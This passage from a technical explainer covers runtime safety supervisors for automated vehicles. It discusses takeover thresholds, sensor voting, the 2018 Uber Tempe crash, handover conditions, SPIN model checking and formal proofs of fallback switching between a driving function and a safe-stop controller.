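2. The monitor works out its own free space with simpler, more dependable software.
3. A checker passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely within the monitor's free space. Otherwise it blocks the trajectory, and a backup system takes over.

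The monitor's simpler software draws less precise outlines around objects. Suppose it adds 50 centimetres to each side of a parked van, and the commander's planned trajectory passes 40 centimetres from the van. The trajectory is safe, but the checker rejects it because it enters the area the monitor marks as blocked. A more tolerant checker would accept this trajectory, but it would also accept some that hit the van.

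The remedy is for the monitor to send its free space to the commander before the commander plans. If F_com and F_mon are the two free spaces, the commander plans inside their intersection:

trajectory ⊆ F_com ∩ F_mon ⊆ F_mon

The trajectory then lies inside the monitor's free space, and the checker accepts it. In the example, the commander would pass the van at 50 centimetres or more. A faulty monitor can't lead a sound commander into an obstacle, because the intersection never contains space that the commander has classified as blocked. The checker still rejects a faulty commander's trajectory if it leaves the monitor's free space.

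The ride may become less comfortable because the car has less room to manoeuvre. The two channels also need a fast, well-timed connection, because the disagreement could return if the checker used a newer free space than the one the commander had received.

**The proof.** Mehmed and colleagues used k-induction, a method for proving that a property holds at every step of a system's operation. Ordinary induction shows that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. In k-induction, the argument can use several earlier steps:

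- The property holds in every state that the system can reach within its first k − 1 steps.
- Whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the following one.

They modelled an ideal system that never fails and a real one whose commander and monitor can fail at any step, then compared the outputs. For the original design, they had to assume the very point in question, that a sound monitor accepts every trajectory from a sound commander. After adding the exchange of free space, they could drop that assumption.

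The final theorem shows that whenever the commander is sound, the real system produces the ideal trajectory unless the monitor has failed. If the monitor has failed, the system either produces no trajectory, so the backup takes over, or produces a different one that passes the check. A sound monitor therefore never causes an unneeded takeover from a sound commander. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month, and a laptop checks the result in seconds.

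However, the model has no roads, vehicles or distances. It defines a sound commander as one whose trajectory a sound monitor accepts, and assumes that the intersection always contains a usable path when both are working. On a real street, two parked vans might leave a gap of 2.8 metres, which the monitor's margins would reduce to 1.8 metres, too narrow for a car 2 metres wide. The commander could then plan a gentle stop, which is better than a sudden takeover, but the car would still be stuck. The proof shows that the exchange removes this type of disagreement if a path exists, so a developer would have to measure how often one does.

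The proof also assumes that at most one of the commander, the monitor's perception and the checker fails at a time. Mehmed and colleagues assume that a failed checker blocks all trajectories, and they argue that case informally instead of modelling it.

The proof does not cover missed detections. The checker would approve a trajectory that hits a lorry only if the commander planned an unsafe path and the monitor wrongly classified the lorry's position as free space. The single-failure assumption rules out these two failures happening together. If glare blinded both channels, the assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply. Mehmed and colleagues leave missed detections to other measures, such as sufficiently different designs for the two channels.

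In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the supervisor requests a new plan only after rejecting one. They prove that the action finally chosen is safe if the supervisor's check is correct and a safe fallback action always exists. The theorem covers a single moment, so it doesn't account for the time replanning takes. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres during 0.2 seconds of replanning, and the developer must add that distance to the takeover gap. Sharing free space in advance avoids the delay, but it also requires a driving function that can obey such constraints.

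### Combining detections and choosing a threshold

A supervisor can also require agreement between sensors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

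p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

If at least two sensors must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes, no single false detection can trigger the brakes. A rule that braked when any sensor detected a pedestrian would miss only about 6 pedestrians in a billion, but a false alarm from any sensor would stop the car. That figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. BMW's system uses a two-sensor rule, switching to a safe fallback trajectory when the vehicle violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor.

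Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, treat the choice of condition as an optimisation problem. For a takeover rule, it would read:

maximise P(takeover | danger), subject to P(takeover | no danger) ≤ θ

Here θ is the highest acceptable false-alarm probability. Their idea is to look for conditions that mean the same thing when perception is perfect but react differently to errors. In their example, the car divides the road ahead into 15 cells, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six. "At least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are then equivalent in reality. But suppose the detector recognises an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 20% of the time:

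| Occupied cells required | False alarm on an empty road | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

A developer who allowed false alarms on up to 20% of checks would choose five cells. Even six cells would be far from the one-in-a-million chance in the earlier calculation, so the developer would need to add further filtering or replace the detector.

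For more complicated conditions, Fränzle and Hein use an optimisation program to choose how the rule treats combinations of readings that cannot occur. The basic method becomes impractical above about 20 cells. They proposed a shortcut that groups similar combinations, but had not finished implementing it.

The percentages hold only if errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein expect the results to improve exponentially on a finer grid, but smaller neighbouring cells are more likely to share an error. A reflection that fills six cells would defeat the strictest rule in the table. A developer should therefore set the threshold using recorded scenes, in which such errors occur together.

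### Waiting for confirmation

A supervisor can wait for alarms on several consecutive checks before taking control. If false alarms occur independently from one check to the next, requiring two in a row would reduce unneeded takeovers from one every 28 hours to one every 28 million hours. But if each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing to the next check, requiring five in a row prevents only about a third of unneeded takeovers.

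Waiting for five checks need not delay a takeover if the supervisor starts counting early. In the motorway case, the fallback must take control when 0.5 seconds remain. Five checks span 0.4 seconds, so the supervisor can start counting when 0.9 seconds remain. If the driving function brakes during the count, the count stops. But if a child steps into the road when only 0.5 seconds remain, the count finishes 0.4 seconds too late.

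A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how such a delay can use up the available time. An Uber test vehicle hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the software suppressed emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take control. Uber said it added the delay because of concerns about false alarms. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay ended with 0.2 seconds left. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

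Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the software was also designed not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, a design Uber later changed. Braking for a full second at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed by 25 km/h.

The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A confirmation rule should therefore count detections of any object in the way, whatever its label, because a count that restarts with every new label may never finish.

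To handle doubtful detections, *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares camera and laser data and uses a vision-language model to assess objects before a rule-based check of the planned path. This step can remove false detections and add missed objects. In simulation, the complete system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, although in some of the avoided collisions the car stopped and found no way to continue. The danger for a takeover rule is that the model can also remove the detection of a real pedestrian. A developer could let the model only add objects, but would then lose the reduction in unneeded takeovers.

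### Graded responses and separate thresholds

A supervisor can respond to a weak alarm by releasing the throttle or braking gently, and brake hard only if the alarm persists. This makes a false alarm less dangerous for the cars behind, but lengthens the stopping distance when the danger is real. In the stopping example, braking at only 2 metres per second squared for the first half-second increases the braking distance from 18.75 to 23.6 metres, so the supervisor must start braking almost 5 metres earlier.

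Using one threshold everywhere can also cause many unneeded takeovers. *Causal Scene Narration* tests a monitor that brakes hard whenever the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. The monitor lowered the average driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, from 32.49 to 22.02 out of 100. The car repeatedly stopped and restarted until it ran out of time. Ordinary driving can cross this threshold. For example, a car that slows steadily from 10 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared to stop just behind a queue has a time to collision of 1.7 seconds when it starts braking.

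Separate thresholds for each scenario can reduce such errors, but the supervisor must then recognise the scenario correctly. *Causal Scene Narration* also describes a second monitor that compares the planned direction with the route's turn instruction. It does this only before the car enters a junction, because during a turn the planned path looks straight relative to the car and would cause false alarms. The monitor therefore can't detect a wrong direction inside the junction, and a map error could switch the check off in the wrong place.

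### A monitor that never fired

This second monitor had the opposite problem to the braking monitor: it never took control. Its two conditions for taking over from the vision-language-action model were:

- Before a left or right turn, the end of the planned path is not at least 20 degrees to the correct side.
- The model applies throttle, but the car fails to exceed 0.1 metres per second within about 1.5 seconds.

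The researchers confirmed the lack of takeovers by logging 96 simulated runs. Adding the monitor still changed the average driving score, which rose slightly from 32.49 to 33.17 with the model's ordinary text input but fell from 40.45 to 35.74 with the richer scene descriptions that the paper proposes.

The researchers attribute the fall to the monitor's permanent limits on steering (80% of the full range) and throttle (90%). With richer descriptions, the model steered more sharply around hazards, and the steering limit restricted those manoeuvres. This explanation fits the logs, but the researchers did not repeat the test without the limits to confirm it. Without the activation logs, a reader could have attributed the small improvement or the loss to the takeover rule.

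The rule never activated in the 96 runs, which is reasonable evidence that it causes few unneeded takeovers on these routes. If the runs were independent, the rule would probably activate in fewer than about 3% of similar runs. That figure is less certain because the runs repeated the same 16 routes.

The result doesn't show whether the rule would catch a dangerous error. Lax thresholds, a lack of such errors, or a programming error in the check could each explain it. The car did have problems, since it completed less than half of the route distance on average, but the rule may not have been able to detect some of them. For example, a car that stops and applies no throttle does not meet the second condition, however long it stays there.

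To distinguish these explanations, a developer can record how close each run came to the threshold and insert faults, such as reversing the planned direction before a turn. Tsai and Hariri tested their supervisors with inserted faults. If a rule caught all of 3,000 varied and independent faults, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rule misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of that kind.

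## Specifying what follows a takeover and checking the switching logic

Even a takeover rule that catches every inserted fault is incomplete unless it also specifies the fallback, the response if the fallback fails, and the condition for returning control to the driving function. Each of these adds states to the supervisor's logic, and the supervisor could get stuck in one of them or move to the wrong one. But this logic is usually small enough for a computer to check every state.

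### A fallback with a backup

Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, built a complete sequence for KTH's Research Concept Vehicle, an electric test vehicle. It had to drive itself from one car park to another by road. The supervisor works with six other components:

- a localisation component, which supplies the GPS position and reports GPS failures;
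- two path planners, one for roads and one for car parks, which report whether they have found a path;
- a trajectory planner, which turns the path into speeds and headings;
- a safe-stop planner, which looks for a way to stop, preferably outside the traffic lanes;
- a controller, which follows the normal trajectory or the safe-stop trajectory, or brakes as hard as possible.

This supervisor also manages the normal trip by requesting each path and passing it on at the right time. Under two internal safety constraints, it starts a safe stop if the GPS fails or a path planner finds no path. The planners are conventional software, but the supervisor uses only their reports of success or failure, so similar logic could supervise a learned driving function.

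The safe-stop planner uses a stored library of trajectories:

1. Before the vehicle drives, engineers define a grid of starting states and possible stopping positions around it.
2. For each pair, a computer looks for the best trajectory within the vehicle's physical limits and stores it if one exists.
3. During the drive, the planner selects the stored trajectories that match the current speed.
4. It rejects any that would hit an obstacle on the vehicle's current map of occupied space.
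5. It scores the others by where they end and how long they take, and chooses the best.

The slow calculations are finished before the drive, but the library may contain no usable trajectory when a failure occurs, for example if a parked lorry blocks the roadside. In Pek and Althoff's method, by contrast, the vehicle always keeps a trajectory that it has already verified.

If the safe-stop planner fails, the supervisor orders emergency braking. This will probably stop the vehicle in a traffic lane, which Krook and colleagues consider riskier than stopping at the roadside but safer than driving on with a critical failure. They suggest storing emergency manoeuvres for such cases, but leave open how to guarantee a safe stop if the brakes or steering fail.

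The takeover threshold must leave enough time for the whole sequence. If the safe-stop planner takes 0.3 seconds to report failure, a car at 15 metres per second travels another 4.5 metres before emergency braking can begin. The 22.8-metre takeover gap in the stopping example would have to grow by at least that much. A developer can avoid this delay by running the safe-stop planner continuously, so that the supervisor can check immediately whether a safe stop is available.

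The fallback must also work without the component whose failure triggered it. For instance, a planner that uses the vehicle's map position to find the roadside needs another source for that position after a GPS failure.

### Returning control

In the KTH design, the supervisor never returns control after a safe stop or an emergency stop, because someone must first repair the vehicle and restart its software. This rules out repeated switching, but every unneeded takeover ends the trip. At one unneeded takeover per car every 28 hours, the rate in the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 cars in constant use would have about 36 cars stranded every hour.

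A supervisor that returns control during the trip needs a condition for doing so. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from a system that combines learned driving models with programmed "skills" for manoeuvres such as merging or passing an obstacle. A skill also has to hand control to a learned model in moving traffic, although it is not a safety supervisor.

The system distinguishes between *completion*, when the skill has finished its task, and *readiness*, when the model can continue from the vehicle's present state. After a merge or crossing, it checks that:

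- the vehicle has left the area where its path conflicted with other traffic;
- the vehicle would have room to brake, hold its speed or accelerate over the next 2 seconds;
- the gaps in front and behind meet the RSS distance;
- the vehicle is not travelling faster than the model's speed limit;
- the model is producing valid output.

For the RSS distance, Huang and colleagues assume a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 metres per second squared for the rear vehicle and 6 for the front one. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, the required gap is 13.7 metres. Checking the gap to the vehicle behind matters because the model may brake as soon as it gets control.

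If the checks pass, the model drives for a trial period of up to 2 seconds while the skill remains responsible for the manoeuvre. The system completes the handover if the vehicle moves forward or has a visible reason to wait. Otherwise, the skill can resume control.

In one simulated merge, the vehicle had joined the traffic at 39 km/h, but the model had a limit of 35 km/h and commanded full braking. An immediate handover would have made the vehicle brake hard in that traffic. The skill instead kept driving for 0.4 seconds until the checks passed, and the system accepted the model after a 0.2-second trial.

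Huang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that handed over control as soon as the skill had completed its task. They ran each version once on 62 simulated routes:

| Result | Checks and trial | Immediate handover |
|---|---|---|
| Successful routes, out of 62 | 60 | 55 |
| Successes on 44 routes covering every interaction type | 42 | 41 |
| Successes on 18 routes with difficult interactions | 18 | 14 |
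| Collisions with vehicles | 0 | 4 |

Four of the five additional successes came from the difficult routes, which the researchers had chosen because the learned model did badly on them. They had also used routes from the same benchmark to develop the system. The results support checking readiness, but the improvement could therefore be smaller on new routes. The comparison removed the checks and the trial together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

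A safety supervisor needs a stricter condition for returning control, because a driving function that has just failed to brake for a stopped car could easily pass a short trial on an empty road. The condition should therefore depend on the cause of the takeover. If the vehicle left its operational design domain because of fog, the supervisor could return control once visibility had stayed well above the limit for a set time. If the driving function's software crashed, it could regain control after restarting and passing a self-test while the vehicle was stationary. If it failed to respond to a hazard for an unknown reason, the supervisor should not return control during that trip. The supervisor should also use its own perception for these checks, whereas ROSE-Drive relies on learned perception that some of its driving models share.

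### Preventing rapid switching

Hysteresis stops small measurement errors from switching control back and forth, but it does not prevent repeated switching if the driving function keeps recreating the same hazard. In the earlier example, the supervisor takes over below 40 metres and returns control at 60. If a faulty driving function then closes the gap at 5 metres per second, the supervisor takes over again after four seconds, and the cycle repeats.

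A minimum time in the fallback slows this cycle but does not end it. A developer can also limit how many times control returns to the machine-learning function, for example by keeping the supervisor in control after the second takeover of a trip.

ROSE-Drive combines several of these measures to choose between two controllers that track the same path. It switches from a conventional controller to a learned one when the tracking error exceeds a limit for 0.3 seconds, and switches back when the error stays below half that limit for 0.5 seconds. The learned controller can run for at most 3 seconds, and a 1-second waiting period also limits repeated switching.

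A safety supervisor's waiting time may delay the return of control but must never delay a takeover. Suppose a supervisor could not take over for 2 seconds after returning control. In the motorway case, if the car in front began to brake just after the return, the 1.5 seconds in which braking can prevent the crash would pass before the supervisor could act. Rules for safe repeated switching also need a proof about the vehicle's motion, because each switch can start from a different speed and position.

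### Writing the requirements in temporal logic

Krook and colleagues wrote seven requirements for their supervisor in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how a system's state may change over time. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment from now on", as in the repaired rule, except that LTL's F has no time limit. The paper prints G as a square and F as a diamond.

The order of the operators matters. "G F *stopped*" means that the vehicle will always stop again at some later time, although it may drive between stops. "F G *stopped*" means that the vehicle eventually stops for good.

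The following table shortens the formulas with these symbols:

- K₁, K₂ and K₃ mean that the planners have found the path through the first car park, the road path and the path through the second car park.
- E₁, E₂ and E₃ mean that the supervisor has requested the corresponding path but the planner has not succeeded.
- T₁ and T₂ are the points where the vehicle enters and leaves the road.
- Y means that the supervisor has requested a safe stop and the safe-stop planner has succeeded. N means that it has requested one and the planner has not succeeded.

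| Name | Requirement in prose | Printed formula, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| missionComplete | The system never halts in an invalid state, and a safe or emergency stop is final | G F goal or F G safe stop or F G emergency stop |
| stopInTheEnd | The speed always eventually becomes zero | G F (speed = 0) |
| allPathsKnown | If the vehicle stops at the goal, it has all its paths | G (goal → K₁ and K₂ and K₃) |
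| driveOnlyOnPaths | The vehicle passes the end of a path only if it has the next one, and never passes the goal | G ((position > 0 → K₁) and (position > T₁ → K₂) and (position > T₂ → K₃)) |
| safeStop | A safe stop happens only after an error and if the safe-stop planner succeeded | G (safe stop → GPS failure or E₁ or E₂ or E₃ and Y) |
| unsafeStop | An emergency stop happens only after an error and if the safe-stop planner failed | G (emergency stop → GPS failure or E₁ or E₂ or E₃ and N) |
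| failure | After an error, the vehicle makes a safe stop, or an emergency stop if the safe-stop planner fails | G (GPS failure → F (safe stop or emergency stop)) |

### Checking every state with SPIN

SPIN is a *model checker*, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a model for one that violates a requirement. Krook (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, explains the method, which has four steps:

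1. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. For the KTH vehicle, the model contained six software components that exchange messages, and a simple model of the vehicle's movement along its path.
2. SPIN negates the requirement and builds a small machine that recognises any behaviour that violates it.
3. It combines this machine with the model and explores the states that the combination can reach.
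4. If it finds a violation, it reports the sequence of states that led there. If it searches everything and finds none, the requirement holds for the model.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as driving beyond the last known path. A finite sequence of states is enough to disprove it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as stopping after a GPS failure. To disprove it, SPIN has to find a loop that the system could repeat forever without the vehicle stopping.

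SPIN checked all seven requirements in 247 seconds and found no violations. The missionComplete requirement took the longest, 136 seconds, and SPIN explored about 127 million transitions between states to check it. The four safety properties took 10 seconds each.

Krook and colleagues also gave SPIN a deliberately false property, "the vehicle never reaches its goal". SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds by finding a trip that ended at the goal. Without this check, a modelling mistake that made the GPS fail on every trip could have gone unnoticed, because a vehicle that always made a safe stop could still meet all seven requirements.

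The same technique can test the fallback. If a modelling mistake made safe stops impossible, the safeStop formula would hold automatically, because it applies only when a safe stop happens. A developer should therefore also check that SPIN refutes "the vehicle never makes a safe stop" and "the vehicle never makes an emergency stop". Krook and colleagues report this kind of check only for the goal.

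### Where the formulas and the prose differ

**Missing brackets.** By the usual convention, "and" applies before "or", just as multiplication comes before addition. The end of the printed unsafeStop formula therefore means:

GPS failure or E₁ or E₂ or (E₃ and N)

A GPS failure makes this condition true whether or not the safe-stop planner has failed. A supervisor that braked hard in its lane after every GPS failure, even with a safe roadside stop available, could satisfy all seven printed formulas. The prose forbids this. The intended condition needs another pair of brackets:

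(GPS failure or E₁ or E₂ or E₃) and N

The safeStop formula has the same problem. However, a program that applied the operators strictly from left to right would read the unbracketed version as intended. The paper refers readers to SPIN's documentation for what the operators mean, so without brackets the printed formulas do not establish which version SPIN checked.

The prose version of "failure" covers any error, but its formula covers only GPS failures. The missionComplete formula covers some other errors. For example, if a path planner failed and the vehicle waited forever at the car park exit, it would violate that formula because it would reach neither the goal nor a final stop.

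The prose version of driveOnlyOnPaths requires that the vehicle never pass the goal. The printed formula omits this condition, and the researchers' poster, *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, also leaves it out of the prose. The supervisor's proof therefore depends on the model's assumption that the trajectory planner stops the vehicle at the goal.

The "failure" formula has no deadline, so a vehicle that drove for an hour after losing GPS and then stopped would satisfy it. A takeover rule needs a time limit, such as the F[0, s] in the repaired rule. A time limit also makes the requirement easier to test, because a single recording can show that the vehicle missed the deadline.

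The formulas count a planner as failed if the supervisor has requested a plan and the planner has not succeeded. Unless the model defines these terms more narrowly, a planner that is still working also counts as failed. The supervisor could then order emergency braking without waiting for the safe-stop planner to finish, even with the correct brackets in the formulas.

To catch such differences, a developer can describe a few behaviours that the prose forbids and check that the formulas reject them. Hard braking when a roadside stop is available would be a good test.

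### From the model to the vehicle

Krook and colleagues first designed the supervisor as a diagram of states and transitions. Software translated the diagram into the code that ran on the vehicle, but the researchers translated it by hand into the model for SPIN. A mistake in the manual translation could make the proof apply to different logic from the logic on the vehicle. The researchers would also have to update the model whenever they changed the supervisor.

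They compared the sequence of states in the SPIN model, simulations and the vehicle to look for such differences. In a simulated trip, they injected a GPS failure, and the vehicle promptly stopped outside the traffic lanes. When they repeated the failure in a real drive, the vehicle stopped beside the road. This shows that the sequence can work on a real vehicle, but they tested only one kind of failure, which the localisation component reports directly.

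A supervisor for a learned driving function has to detect less obvious failures, such as a network that misjudges the car in front. Detecting the hazardous states that should trigger a safe stop is, according to Krook and colleagues, "a non-trivial problem left for future research". Their proof covers what the supervisor does once it receives a failure signal, and it assumes that the other components behave as modelled, for example that emergency braking always stops the vehicle.

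The model's size is another limit. Krook reports that SPIN could not handle paths much longer than 1,500 position steps. The supervisor's logic does not depend on path length, so an engineer can argue that the result applies to longer paths, but SPIN proves it only for the length in the model.

### Generating the supervisor from its requirements

With *synthesis*, engineers write the requirements and a model of the surroundings, and a program generates logic that satisfies them. Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, tried this for the last part of the same trip, the path through the second car park. They used two programs:

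- **Supremica** removes every action that could lead to a violation and allows all the others. Its result had 116 states. Where several actions are allowed, another component must choose between them.
- **TuLiP** treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and chooses an action for each situation. Its result had 73 states and could run without another component to make the choices.

Each program needed less than a second. But synthesis could not use the detailed model of the vehicle's position, because the result would have worked for only one path length, and allowing the length to vary created too many states. The researchers therefore reduced the vehicle's movement to "stopped" and "driving". The generated logic cannot express a requirement such as "do not crash", so other components have to prevent collisions.

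They also dropped the "failure" requirement, arguing that a safe stop may be unnecessary if the GPS fails just before the vehicle reaches its goal. This is reasonable in a car park, but a supervisor for road traffic would need a precise limit for "just before".

The requirement that emergency braking be a last resort was again formalised incorrectly. In prose, the supervisor could brake hard only if no safe stop was available, but the formula required only that an error had occurred. TuLiP's logic happened to use emergency braking correctly, so the mistake did not show in its behaviour. Supremica's logic exposed the mistake by allowing both a safe stop and emergency braking after a sensor failure. If the researchers had used only TuLiP, a later change to the requirements could have made the generated logic brake hard unnecessarily while still satisfying every formula.

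TuLiP's logic also initially stopped the vehicle by removing its path, as if a moving vehicle could stop instantly, and the researchers had to add a requirement to prevent this. Synthesis therefore removes programming mistakes but makes the result depend even more on complete requirements and a realistic model. It also gives little help when requirements contradict each other, because the programs return an empty result.

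Engineers can look for such mistakes by inspecting the generated logic, but Krook found this very difficult above about 20 closely connected states. Both results were several times larger than that. For a supervisor with a few modes, handwritten logic checked with SPIN may be easier to review. Synthesis is more useful when the requirements change often, because engineers don't have to rewrite the logic each time.

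Krook's later doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, presents a way to automatically connect detailed models with simpler ones. It also concludes that the output of formal tools can support the argument that a vehicle's decision logic is safe, but this argument places formal requirements on the vehicle's other subsystems and its surroundings.

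## Proving that the takeover comes early enough

SPIN can check that the supervisor orders a stop after every failure signal, but not that the vehicle stops before it hits something. Whether it stops in time depends on speeds and distances, which change continuously, so a proof has to combine the supervisor's logic with equations of motion. Engineers call this combination a *hybrid system*. Researchers have proved takeover rules in two logics for hybrid systems. One treats driving as a program that another program can interrupt. The other, differential dynamic logic, is older and has its own theorem prover, KeYmaera X.

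### A statement with five parts

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed specifying a program by a *precondition*, which must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition*, which is then true when it ends. Hasuo compares an RSS condition to a precondition: if the gap is long enough now, braking from now on will be safe. Eberhart and colleagues develop this idea into statements of the form:

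A : [P] α [Q] : G

Here α is a manoeuvre, written as a program that includes the cars' motion. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A is an assumption about the surroundings and G is a guarantee, and both apply throughout the manoeuvre. In words, if P is true at the start, G stays true for as long as A does. If A stays true to the end, the manoeuvre finishes with Q true.

For a car braking behind another, P could be "the gap exceeds the RSS distance" and Q "the car has stopped". A could be "the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared" and G "the cars do not touch". If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared after three seconds, the statement still covers the first three seconds but not the time after.

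The printed definition requires Q whenever the manoeuvre ends, even if A has failed. That would make one of the paper's examples false, so Q must be required only if A has not failed, as in the wording above.

The logic distinguishes three kinds of variable. Software variables can jump between values, while positions and speeds change only continuously. Environment variables, such as another car's acceleration, can at any moment take any value that A allows. A single proof therefore covers a lead car that brakes, speeds up and brakes again at unpredictable times.

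### Interrupting the driving function

The program α ↓ C ("α as long as C") runs α and stops it the instant that C becomes false, even halfway through a manoeuvre. An ordinary program loop would check C only between repetitions, so it could let a ten-second lane change finish first. The fallback construct adds a second program:

α →C β means: run α ↓ C, and if C has failed, run β

A developer can add another condition, D, that is checked when α finishes by itself. If D is false, β runs anyway.

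Now let α be a learned driving function about which nobody has proved anything, and let β be the fallback. Eberhart and colleagues show that the combination is safe if the switching condition C ensures two things:

1. The guarantee G holds until the switch, including the instant of the switch.
2. The fallback's precondition P holds at that instant.

Once the supervisor takes control, the fallback's own proof applies. The argument requires only that the drive eventually ends, so it holds whatever the driving function decides.

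C is already false when the switch happens, so the proof must treat that instant carefully. If C is "the gap exceeds the safe distance", the gap at that instant exactly equals the safe distance, because positions and speeds cannot jump. The fallback's proof must therefore cover a start at exactly the safe distance. But if C is "the car in front is not braking", it can become false abruptly, and this gives no information about the gap.

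In the logic, the switch also happens without delay, so the response time in the RSS distance has to cover any real delay.

### A strong and a weak guarantee in one lane

In the paper's introductory example, a car follows another in one lane and has to stop at or beyond a target position. It plans to brake to a low speed, v_min, hold that speed until the target and then brake to a stop. If the lead car's speed drops to v_min, the fallback brakes to a stop immediately. The combined program has two guarantees:

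| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the lead car | Stays faster than v_min, with limited acceleration and braking | Limited acceleration and braking |
| Precondition | The gap exceeds the RSS distance | The same |
| Postcondition | The car has stopped at or beyond the target | The car has stopped |
| Throughout | No collision | No collision |

Under the strong assumption, the switch never happens, so the proof needs to cover only the planned drive. Under the weak assumption, the fallback may take over at any time, so the proof can establish only what both programs achieve, which is a stop without a collision.

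The proof of the weak guarantee relies on the gap staying above the RSS distance during the planned drive, so that the fallback's precondition holds at the switch. As printed, the example does not ensure this, because the switching condition tests only the lead car's speed. Suppose the following car travels at v_min, which is 10 metres per second, and the lead car travels at 11. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 and braking of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the RSS distance is 12.8 metres. If the gap is 12.9 metres and the lead car brakes at 3.9 for 0.2 seconds, the gap grows to 13.0 metres but the RSS distance grows to 13.8.

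The cars still don't collide, because the printed assumption also limits the lead car to gentler braking than the fallback's. If the lead car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, as the RSS distance allows, the example would be unsafe. Suppose the lead car is 2.4 metres ahead at 17 metres per second, just over the RSS distance of 2.3 metres. The gap grows to 5.5 metres while the lead car brakes to 10 metres per second, and the fallback takes over only then. The following car needs 12.5 metres to stop and the lead car 6.25, so the gap is about 80 centimetres too short. A developer can prevent this by including the gap in the switching condition, as the researchers do in their larger case study.

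### Proving that the switching ends

If the supervisor can return control, the proof must also show that the conditions under which the driving function may drive hold at every return. Eberhart and colleagues prove this separately from *termination*, the property that the drive ends. A car that switched between two controllers forever might never reach the roadside, even if it never collided. In a mathematical model, it could even switch infinitely often within a second.

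They give two ways to exclude endless switching:

- **A counter** increases by one at each takeover. After N returns, the supervisor lets the next fallback run to completion.
- **A timer** allows a return only after the fallback has run for at least ε seconds, and never later than T seconds into the drive. If ε is 2 seconds and T is 60, at most 30 returns are possible.

Both methods restrict only the return of control. The counter's limit applies no matter how quickly the switches occur, while the timer also prevents very short fallbacks.

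### Layered supervisors for pulling over

In the larger case study, a car must cross a multi-lane road and stop at a set point on the shoulder, with three other cars nearby. The group had already derived a fallback that reaches this point if the other cars hold their speed. If one of them brakes, the planned gap may close before the car can merge.

The researchers therefore gave this pull-over fallback its own supervisor. The outer supervisor switches from the driving function to the pull-over fallback, and the inner one switches from the pull-over fallback to a simpler one, which keeps the RSS distance in the current lane but no longer tries to reach the stopping point.

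| Assumption about the other cars | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| They hold their speed | The car keeps the RSS distance to cars ahead and ends at the set point on the shoulder |
| They may change speed, but cars behind keep their own RSS distance | The car keeps the RSS distance to cars ahead |

The inner supervisor leaves the pull-over fallback in charge only while the car has the RSS distance in its own lane and in any lane it is about to enter, and no other car is accelerating or braking. It requires larger margins to return control to the fallback than to leave the fallback in control. The proof of the layered system also assumes that the driving function never skips a lane.

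The printed proof of the complete system shows that the car will be at the set point if the drive ends and the other cars hold their speed. It does not show that the drive ends, so a developer would have to add a counter or timer to rule out endless switching.

Two of the assumptions would cause difficulty on a road. Measured accelerations are almost never exactly zero, so the inner supervisor would need a tolerance, and the proof for constant speeds would need a matching margin. The vehicle itself can also break the assumption about cars behind. If it merged 3 metres in front of another car, that car would no longer have its RSS distance, and the weak guarantee would not cover anything that happened afterwards. Safe merging therefore needs a separate requirement on the vehicle.

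The simulations used a research planner from Mazda as the driving function. It generates many short paths and chooses the one with the best score. The researchers varied the stopping point, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. No collisions occurred, and the car reached the shoulder whenever the other cars did not brake.

Another car did brake in two reported runs. The vehicle started at 14 metres per second and the others at 10. In the first run, the stopping point was 180 metres away, and the pull-over fallback accelerated to merge in front of a car in the next lane. The car ahead then braked at 3 metres per second squared, so the simpler fallback took over and slowed the vehicle in its lane. Once the car ahead had finished braking, the pull-over fallback regained control, completed the same merge and reached the shoulder.

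In the second run, the stopping point was 120 metres away and the car ahead braked for two seconds. The first merge was no longer safe, so the pull-over fallback merged behind the other car and still reached the stopping point. The paper does not report how many runs were done, so the simulations are better evidence that the software implements the design than that the assumptions fit real traffic.

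### Differential dynamic logic

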